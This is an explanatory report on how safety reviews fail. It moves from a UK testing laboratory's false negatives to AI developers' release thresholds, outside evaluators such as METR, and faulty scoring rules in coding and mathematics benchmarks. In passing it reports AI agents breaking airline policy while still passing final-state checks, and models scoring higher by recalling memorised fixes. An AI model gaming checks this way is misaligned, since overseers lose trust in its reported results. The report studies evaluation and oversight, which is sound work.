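An organisation can easily assume that a document has been reviewed because people received it. Test and Trace emailed Immensa's figures to a long list of people every day, but the email did not ask any of them to judge whether a laboratory's share of positives was plausible. Anyone checking the distribution list would still have concluded that the right teams were informed. Beech likewise received the 65-volt specification but did not trace its effect on the switches. A distribution list records who could have noticed a problem. To get a review, an organisation has to name a reviewer and ask them for an answer.

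The same confusion can affect complaints. In February 2021, during Immensa's first contract, officials in Wales warned Test and Trace that the laboratory was finding suspiciously many positives among care home staff without symptoms. This would have been the opposite of the fault that autumn, but it also concerned the laboratory's accuracy. Test and Trace asked Immensa for an explanation and pasted the company's findings into its reply. UKHSA could not establish whether anyone in Test and Trace had reviewed them. In April, Welsh microbiologists sent a more detailed report, and neither side has found a reply to it.

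A signature is also weak evidence unless someone recorded what the signer was confirming. "Approved" beside the accreditation row could have meant that the laboratory was accredited, had applied or was willing to apply. Later readers would assume the strongest meaning. The reply to Wales had a similar weakness. It said that Immensa had followed its own procedure and the manufacturer's instructions, which is verification, but the microbiologists wanted to know whether the results were true. A more useful question for the validation team would have been "What is the smallest amount of virus this laboratory reports as positive, and who has confirmed it?" A reviewer who cannot answer that has a clear reason not to sign.

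Conditional approvals also fail when nothing happens after a condition is missed. Testing was conditional on the documents missing in December 2020 and the full report due in mid-September 2021, but it went ahead without them. Once a laboratory is working, its managers gain nothing by finishing the paperwork, and the officials who approved it have moved on to other laboratories. In August, the people who set the deadline also failed to tell the team best placed to read the report. An overdue condition looked the same as one Immensa had met, because neither led to further action. Test and Trace could have avoided this by making its approval expire after 14 days unless a named person confirmed that the report had arrived and was satisfactory.

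Changes often go to fewer people than the original document did, because the person making a change usually decides who needs to see it. Large changes go to everyone, and small ones go to a few colleagues. Someone who has overlooked a danger will think the change is small, so a dangerous change can reach only a few people. Boeing did not send a revised assessment of the larger MCAS movement because it judged that the movement did not increase the hazard, a judgement that an outside specialist might have questioned.

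The person who calls a change small is usually right. NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023), which helps inspectors decide what deserves formal attention, describes a plant that replaced one type of valve with another and forgot to update the drawing. The NRC treats this as minor if the right valve is in place and only the drawing is wrong. It is more serious if engineers have used the drawing for another calculation or modification, because people who never heard about the replacement may have based their work on the old valve's characteristics. The person who changes a valve can rarely know who will rely on the drawing years later.

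Document routing sometimes leaves out the right reader from the start. Test and Trace's experts on accreditation worked in the validation team, but the agency did not involve them in writing Immensa's contracts or judging its bids. Both contracts required accreditation, but officials had already decided not to enforce it and had not recorded that decision. None of the second contract's five original performance indicators measured whether the results were correct. UKHSA's investigators concluded that the validation team's knowledge would have been worth more to the bidding process than any independence the team kept by staying out of it.

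### What routing costs

The strongest argument for routing is that the necessary knowledge often exists and takes little time to use. Without any new research, an engineer at Beech could have found the fault in minutes by comparing the switch's voltage rating with the new specification, and an official could have found the fault at Immensa in an afternoon by comparing its share of positives with those of other laboratories.

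Document routing slows approval. If a test plan needs ten signatures in sequence and each takes two working days, approval takes four weeks. In a pandemic, that delay could do more harm than a flawed approval. Before COVID-19, a laboratory typically needed 6 to 12 months to gain accreditation, and UKAS stopped visiting laboratories for about half a year in 2020. If Test and Trace had insisted on accreditation, it would have had very few laboratories during the first waves. The investigators agreed that an imperfect process was better than none. The laboratories ran almost 150 million PCR tests, and at the time of the report, Immensa's was the only serious incident that anyone had identified in the public testing programme it belonged to.

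By September 2021, urgency was a weaker reason not to wait for the verification report. UKHSA reports that the programme was then running about 400,000 tests a day and had capacity for more than 800,000. Other laboratories could probably have taken Immensa's 10,000 a day while officials waited two weeks for the report. In a separate account of its reforms, UKHSA (2022) writes that the network was at maximum capacity when officials made these decisions. That may describe earlier phases of the pandemic, but it does not fit the investigators' figures for September.

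Slow routing also delays corrections. If the laboratory had stayed open while a new threshold went through a four-week approval process, it would have issued about 27,000 more false negatives, at the average rate of about 950 a day. UKHSA avoided that by suspending the laboratory after a single meeting. An organisation can get much of the benefit of routing at less risk if it lets any responsible person stop a test or tighten a limit at once, and requires the full list of approvals only for restarting the test or loosening the limit. Someone must still make sure that the permanent correction follows, because it can be delayed, as it was when the reactor operator with the doubtful water level put off its application.

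Long lists of approvers can also make each one less careful. Suppose only one person in an organisation is likely to recognise a particular wrong limit, and she has an 80% chance of catching it if she decides alone. The organisation then adds 11 signatories, each with a 2% chance. If she reads less thoroughly because so many others are checking, and her chance falls to 40%, the 12 of them together will catch the error only 52% of the time, while the extra signatures make the document look safer than it is. These figures are invented, but the trial of nurses' double-checking described earlier found a similar loss of effort among its less experienced participants.

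A sensible routing list is therefore short and gives each person a different question. For a pump test, the safety analyst might confirm the required flow, the test engineer might confirm that the gauges can measure it, and the operations manager might confirm that staff can carry out the procedure. Each would know that nobody else was checking the same thing. Colleagues who only need to know about the test can receive a copy marked as information, not as a request for approval.

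UKHSA has made some similar reforms. It now monitors reports on each laboratory's performance daily, and it has strengthened the links between its laboratory oversight and incident teams. It has also improved its records of investigations, which previously did not systematically include the reasons for decisions or the names of those consulted. With these details, a later reader can see if nobody consulted the person who had the relevant knowledge. UKHSA has not published evidence that these changes catch errors sooner.

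There is little evidence of how many errors document routing catches. Investigators write long reports when routing fails, but when a safety analyst corrects a wrong number in a draft, the correction is rarely recorded. The 1990s inspections show that errors survived under Appendix B, but not how many more there would have been without it. To measure the benefit, organisations would need to keep their drafts and record which reader changed each limit and why.

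Even perfect routing cannot deliver knowledge that nobody has, and in 1973 nobody knew how hydrogen affected fuel cladding. Once researchers had results, routing them to whoever was responsible for the 17% limit could have helped. But routing usually starts when a document changes, and in this case only the fuel had changed.

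## How do AI developers set release thresholds, and who checks them?

In the United States, an AI developer writes its own release threshold, chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results. No regulator approves the threshold first, as the NRC does when it licenses a reactor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also keeps a public log of changes to its policy, so its mistakes are easier to find than other developers' mistakes, though not necessarily more common.

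### From a feared harm to a release decision

Developers fear, among other harms, that someone with ordinary scientific training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. To set a threshold for this risk, they first describe in words the ability that would make it likely. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's similar "High" threshold covers models that can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

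Nobody can safely test that ability directly, so the developer needs a substitute, such as questions about laboratory problems or a trial in which volunteers plan an experiment with and without the model. The developer then has to decide what score would be worrying. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls this score an alert threshold, and the company aims to set it low enough to give a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. Finally, someone weighs the results and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait.

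Developers usually describe their thresholds in words without publishing the numbers. Anthropic removed fixed tests from its policy in October 2024 and instead required its staff to argue, from the best evidence available, that a model was far enough from the threshold. It reasoned that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. These are fair points, but if nobody writes the number down, a second person cannot check it.

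xAI did write numbers down. Its framework of August 2025 allowed release if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anyone can verify results against limits like these. Validating them is harder, because the framework did not derive either limit from an amount of harm. If a model refused at random and answered 4.9% of the time, it would pass, yet a user who made the same request 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer.

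The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to set "risk acceptance criteria" for each large-scale risk, normally as tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Developers must also leave a safety margin and justify their choices. The Code does not set the limits itself, so two developers can sign it and accept quite different levels of risk.

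At Anthropic, the decision starts with a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company should do. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve it in advance if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous.

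A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold. Anthropic's earlier policies implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this. The company argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Williams and Freund report a second argument, that a company has a reason not to admit crossing a limit when the consequences are severe. Milder consequences should make the admission easier but also make it matter less, and Williams and Freund fear that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

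### Thresholds that Anthropic has had to rewrite

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the threshold at which AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up. It has changed it three times in 2026.

| Version of the policy | When a model or models cross the threshold | Problem that came to light |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | A model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | The company found it increasingly hard to rule this out |
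| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The words had two meanings |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | AI doubles the pace of overall progress in AI capabilities | It was unclear what to do if AI sped research up while something else slowed it down |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason | METR, an outside evaluator, thought models might have crossed it before the company said so |

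Readers noticed that a sentence in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was ambiguous. It could refer to doubling the rate at which AI improves or to doubling the productivity of researchers, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes. The difference can be large. If, for illustration, progress rose with the square root of research effort because experiments also need computers and time, doubling everyone's productivity would speed up progress by only 41%. Productivity would have to quadruple for progress to double, so a team using the productivity meaning would raise the alarm much earlier.

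Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic meant the rate of progress, and the company said that this did not significantly change the policy. That is true for readers who had already understood the sentence that way, but for everyone else the limit changed a great deal. No test could have exposed the ambiguity, because each reader could apply their own interpretation consistently and get a sensible result.

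Version 3.4 explains the arithmetic. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect is a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' growth in one, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not 18-fold. The company also chose a demanding baseline. Progress must be twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

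The July revision also settled whether the threshold would be met if AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, leaving progress at its old speed. Anthropic decided that it would not, because there would be good reason to expect the trend to continue instead of accelerating. But AI would already be making progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be, and the threshold would give no warning until the shortage ended. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

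The earliest change in the table is the hardest to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic also dropped its commitment that, once a model crossed the lower threshold, it would produce a full argument that it had dealt with the resulting risks. The timing deserves suspicion, because the threshold rose just as the company's models were approaching it. But the old threshold may have been in the wrong place, and Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the danger of sabotage by such models without waiting for them to cross it.

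In May 2026, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the feared threat more closely. Version 3.0 had covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The threshold now covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, so it includes less destructive weapons than before. But the model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. A model that greatly helped experts without replacing such a specialist could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. A summary such as "threshold revised" would not show that the limit became stricter about how destructive a weapon must be and more lenient about how much help a model can give.

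The new wording also compares the team's position with what it would be if the best AI models were still those of 2023. This fixed baseline avoids the gradual build-up of risk that a developer can miss when it compares each new model only with existing ones.

Some of Anthropic's errors were in its tests. Its first policy required a safety buffer, so that a warning would come early enough even if the next model had six times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with efficiency. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after a year, it admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer. It had no technique that could predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk to be minimal.

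The same review found that staff had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic began to track the missing techniques systematically. It dealt with the other two problems by changing the policy, removing the sixfold buffer and extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It had reasons for both changes, including that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Still, when a review of this kind finds that a company hasn't followed its own rule, the company can respond by relaxing the rule.

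### When the limit is right and the test is too weak

A correct threshold doesn't help if testers fail to draw out what the model can do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects examples in which the same model, or the same test, produced very different scores.

| What testers measured | Lower score | Higher score | Known difference in method |
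|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.21, from Anthropic | 0.51, from METR | Not explained |
| A Meta model on one set of hacking tests | 5%, from Meta | 100%, from other researchers | Better elicitation |
| A Google DeepMind model on the company's only AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72, from the same company | Several attempts per task instead of one |

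If the release threshold on the first test had been 0.40, Sonnet 3.6 would have passed when Anthropic tested it and failed when METR did. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24, so the score differed ten times as much between testers as between models. Someone checking only whether 0.40 was the right limit would have missed the difference between testers.

Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, since companies do not publish enough for a systematic comparison. The examples show that large gaps occur, but not how often. He also doubts that Meta's model was dangerous, so the company's conclusion may have been true even though its test could not support it.

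The number of attempts explains the DeepMind gap. A model with a 10% chance of completing a task on each try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Anthropic once planned to count one success in ten tries as a pass, because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeded that often. Anthropic and OpenAI later gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks. The fair number of attempts depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a would-be poisoner may have no safe way to find out which of ten recipes is right, so allowing ten attempts could overstate the danger in his case.

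Anthropic replied publicly that its RE-Bench scores "are not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse and accepts that there may have been a good reason, but thinks Anthropic should have given it. DeepMind's reply was more useful because the company recalculated its score and published the result.

One reader of the analysis defended lenient limits, arguing that tests of this period did not require models to remember things over long stretches of work or to go on learning, so high scores exaggerated how useful a model would be in practice. That may be a good reason to set a high threshold, but it does not justify weak elicitation. If a developer underestimates a model's ability and compares the result with a limit that is too low, the two errors may cancel out, but nobody will know whether they did. A tester who wants to allow for the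 gap between tests and real work should measure the model's best performance and state the allowance separately.

Many of the reports Stein-Perlman read gave no cutoff score. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its High threshold and did not explain what score would have changed that conclusion. Another OpenAI system solved 70% of a set of professional hacking challenges without internet access, and OpenAI again did not say what score would count as dangerous. DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge but did not compare them with human scores.

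Anthropic published thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain them, and Stein-Perlman calls two of them absurd. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, the company wrote that it no longer considered one biology test valid for ruling out danger, because models scored too close to the maximum. In its report on the next generation, Claude 4, it did not mention this and reported that the models scored below the threshold.

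By 2026 that problem had spread. Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that its best task-based tests of AI research ability had become saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Almost every model gets nearly full marks on a saturated test, so a high score shows only that the model has passed the top of the scale. Better elicitation can't fix this, so the developer must look for other evidence that the model is still below the threshold.

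As part of its evidence, Anthropic surveyed its own staff about what the model could do. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, criticised how Anthropic's February Risk Report used the survey. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the model look safer. The same error occurs when a test program records a crashed attack as a failed one.

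METR wrote that if it had only the evidence in the report, it would probably disagree with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It still agreed because its own later tests showed that the model could not do the work in question, and nobody had publicly reported that it could.

### Who may question the limit

Anthropic's policy provides for some reviewers who may question its thresholds and others who may only check whether the company followed it.

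| Review at Anthropic | Who carries it out | May they question the threshold itself? | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review and approval of Risk Reports | Staff, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | The last two can propose a new threshold to the board |
| External review of Risk Reports | Outside specialists such as METR | Yes | Publish their objections |
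| Yearly compliance review | A third party | No | Report that the company broke its own procedures |
| Embedded evaluation, since October 2026 | Six METR staff | Yes | Publish their objections, with fewer restrictions |

Internal reviewers have the best access. Anthropic shares full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team also wrote its own critique of a 2025 pilot report, according to METR's review of that report. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both propose changes to the thresholds and decide whether the company has assessed its models adequately against them. The chief executive also has to keep the business competitive. If the two of them set a limit too high, the next round of approval is unlikely to expose the mistake.

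People with access can still miss problems. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. It then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for the earlier period. The company had applied the threshold and promised the right safeguard, but part of that safeguard was missing.

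External reviewers may cover the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, any disagreement with its main claims, and ways to reduce the risk. The policy lets them publish anything except confidential information, so they can argue that a threshold is too high, but they cannot change it. Anthropic chooses them with the trust's approval, and neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company.

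The policy requires such a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's leaders decide whether the first condition is met, and either they or the trust decide whether the second is. A threshold that is set too high therefore also delays the required review in which reviewers might criticise it. Williams and Freund thought the company was in effect "grading its own homework", but they were writing before April 2026, when the trust gained the power to request a review at any time. Anthropic has also commissioned several reviews that it did not have to.

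The terms of these voluntary reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers were primed by the company's view and had little access to evidence that might contradict it. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, but it did not do so and removed nothing. The reviewers did not change their conclusions.

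The yearly compliance review is much narrower. Under the policy, it covers procedure and "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer checks whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and consulted the trust when it should have. If progress should trigger action at 1.5 times the normal rate, but the policy sets the threshold at 2 times, this review will not catch the error.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits of AI developers. Whether these audits can catch a wrong threshold depends on the standard the auditor uses. An auditor who checks a company against its own published framework will take the limits in that framework as given, just as the yearly reviewer does. The choice of framework also matters. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes the critic Nathan Calvin, who considers that document weaker than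 the main policy because it places no binding conditions on models the company uses internally. Calvin also objects to a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would override significant parts of state law.

STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers published in August 2025, gives outsiders another way to question a threshold. It lists what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological abilities, including how testers prompted the model, how people scored on the same questions and what result would have indicated danger. Readers can grade a company's report against the list. A developer could get full marks for a badly chosen threshold if it explained the threshold clearly, but the reports that Stein-Perlman criticised would have been much easier to challenge if they had contained these details.

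### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started working inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to the access Anthropic's own risk assessors have.

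METR does not need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how models are built, and METR may tell readers what kind it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

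This arrangement fixes one weakness of the earlier reviews, because evaluators who can see the original data don't have to rely on the company's account of it. Money also creates less of a conflict of interest than in many audits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. METR still depends on the companies for access. Embedded evaluators can object to a release, but the announced terms don't let them stop it.

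### A disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed the line

METR's assessment of a claim by Anthropic shows what deeper access can add. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models had not crossed the AI research threshold. Under an earlier agreement, METR examined this claim for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It interviewed researchers and had access to internal test scores, including those of three models more capable than any the public had seen.

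METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. It wrote that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before, which almost exactly matches the definition of doubling in Anthropic's policy. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that the company's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

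thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had kept its old pace, apart from one jump. The acceleration is much harder to deny when unreleased models are included. An outside reader with every public score and the correct threshold could therefore have reached the wrong answer in good faith.

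METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the line for dramatic acceleration.

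Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's amended prospectus. There, Anthropic bases this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. An earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that the company might "imminently" meet the threshold, so METR's review may not have changed Anthropic's mind. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had also admitted that it had not always recognised such accelerations promptly and might miss them in future.

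Both sides could defend their earlier positions because the measurement was too imprecise to show which was right. METR's range for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3 times, and the threshold is 2. With that range, a model would fail if the developer had to show that the speed-up was below 2, but pass if the developer had to act only once someone showed that it was above 2. Anthropic's 2024 policy required showing that a model was far from the threshold. Its present policy treats the threshold as met when the company determines that one of the conditions holds. Changing who has to prove what can matter as much as changing the number, and is easier to overlook.

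METR's conclusions are themselves hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR's researchers disagreed about some of it. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and increase the risk that worried METR. He may be right, but the public now has to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

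The requirements in the November announcement are also unclear. Anthropic must obtain external review only if it concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold. The day before it filed the prospectus, the company published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed it. The company could therefore meet the threshold as an organisation without having a single model that triggers the review. If it had clear evidence that no competitor was close to such a model, the policy would also require it to delay development until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained.

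On 30 November, Amodei announced a further limit, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* notes that in the same essay he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He argued that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and said the company may lengthen the 14-day wait over time.

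## How often are the scoring rules of AI tests wrong?

A scoring rule that marks some tasks wrongly can produce a misleading score even when the developer has set a sensible release threshold and drawn out the model's full ability. Audits of three well-known benchmarks of coding or mathematics skill found faults in at least 16% of the tasks in one, about 30% in another and 42% in the third. These figures do not apply to tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which none of the audits covered.

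### How a program marks one task

Coding benchmarks usually rely on *unit tests*, short programs that run the model's code and check what it does. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from requests that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the request and the old code, and writes a change. The scoring rule counts the change as correct only if it passes all of the tests, which the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the change has not broken anything else.

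Unit tests can reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a request to make a diagram tool read type hints, labels for the kind of data a program uses. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the request, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Unit tests can also accept wrong code if they leave out unusual inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* cites an analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in one version of SWE-bench with incorrect code.

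*String matching* compares the model's text with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the rule accepts any text containing that word, then "It is not Paris" passes, and so does a list of every capital in Europe. A stricter rule can reject a correct answer because of its format, for instance because it doesn't start with "Answer:". In a refusal test, a rule that counts "I'm sorry" as a refusal would mark "I'm sorry you had to wait, here are the steps" as safe.

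For agents that use tools, the scoring rule often checks the *final state*, such as the contents of an airline's database after the agent has dealt with a customer. An agent that books a suitable flight fails if the stored solution contains only another, equally suitable one. An agent can also pass after breaking the airline's policy, as long as the final state is correct. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of simulated airline customers in which 8% to 17% of the actions that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

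Finally, another model, the *judge*, can decide whether an answer is good. A judge can recognise a paraphrase that string matching would reject, but it can also accept nonsense. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, the judge marked an empty reply correct on tasks whose reference answer was "N/A".

A scoring rule that rejects correct work causes false fails on a test of competence but false passes on a test for a dangerous ability.

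### Two audits of coding tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because the original SWE-bench rejected too many correct solutions. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that its safety work on dangerous abilities had to include examining the tests carefully, so that it would not underestimate or overestimate a model.

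Eighteen months later, OpenAI examined the benchmark again. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tests were limiting progress. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests checked for something the request had not mentioned. For example, one request described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven had other faults.

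The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, and the true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best models already scored 80.9%, close to that ceiling, which could explain much of the slowdown.

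Because OpenAI investigated failures, as manufacturers do when a limit seems too strict, its audit was good at finding tests that reject correct code but poor at finding tests that accept wrong code. If a problem's tests are too lenient, o3 will usually pass them, and the problem will not be among the 138.

Three people had independently reviewed each of the 82 faulty problems in 2024 and let them through. Some of these faults are hard to notice by reading. A reviewer who has seen the original solution knows that the function is called `get_annotation` and may not realise that someone who hasn't seen it would have to guess the name. The later reviewers used repeated attempts by models to choose which problems to examine more closely.

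OpenAI also found an error that raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the request did not specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had probably been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, which suggests that it had learned about the change in training. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Strict tests had lowered the models' scores and memory had raised them, so the total could look plausible despite both errors.

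OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from September 2025 by Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also switched to SWE-bench Pro to "ground AI safety discussions", according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which was then about ten months old. Faults in SWE-bench Verified had led OpenAI to audit the newer benchmark in a similar way. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents.

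This time OpenAI started with every task. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated those tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. They formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis, so this was close to an independent check, although they reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged.

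Both figures could be too low, because the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no deeper review. The two groups disagreed most about lenient tests, which let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers reported this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. This disagreement is more worrying than one about strict tests, because nobody complains when a test is too lenient.

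The best model must also have passed some broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of its passes came from broken tasks. The engineers' figure raises that minimum to 105. Some of these solutions may have been correct, but the score doesn't indicate which.

### Errors in a mathematics answer key

The research institute Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. To answer a problem, the model submits a short program that returns a number or another mathematical object, and the scoring rule compares the output with a stored answer. A correct solution gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong or if the problem's wording describes a slightly different problem from the one the stored answer solves.

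FrontierMath dates from November 2024. In May 2026, about 18 months later, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flagged errors. The announcement gives no reason for starting the review. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 out of the original 350 (the 338 that remain plus the 12 removed).

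Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score went up and that their ranking stayed much the same. The errors had therefore mostly counted correct answers as wrong and affected all the models in a similar way. Such errors do little harm when a test is used to rank models, but they matter a great deal when a score is compared with a fixed threshold. In the worst case, if all 147 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, a model able to solve 80% of the problems would have scored only about 46%.

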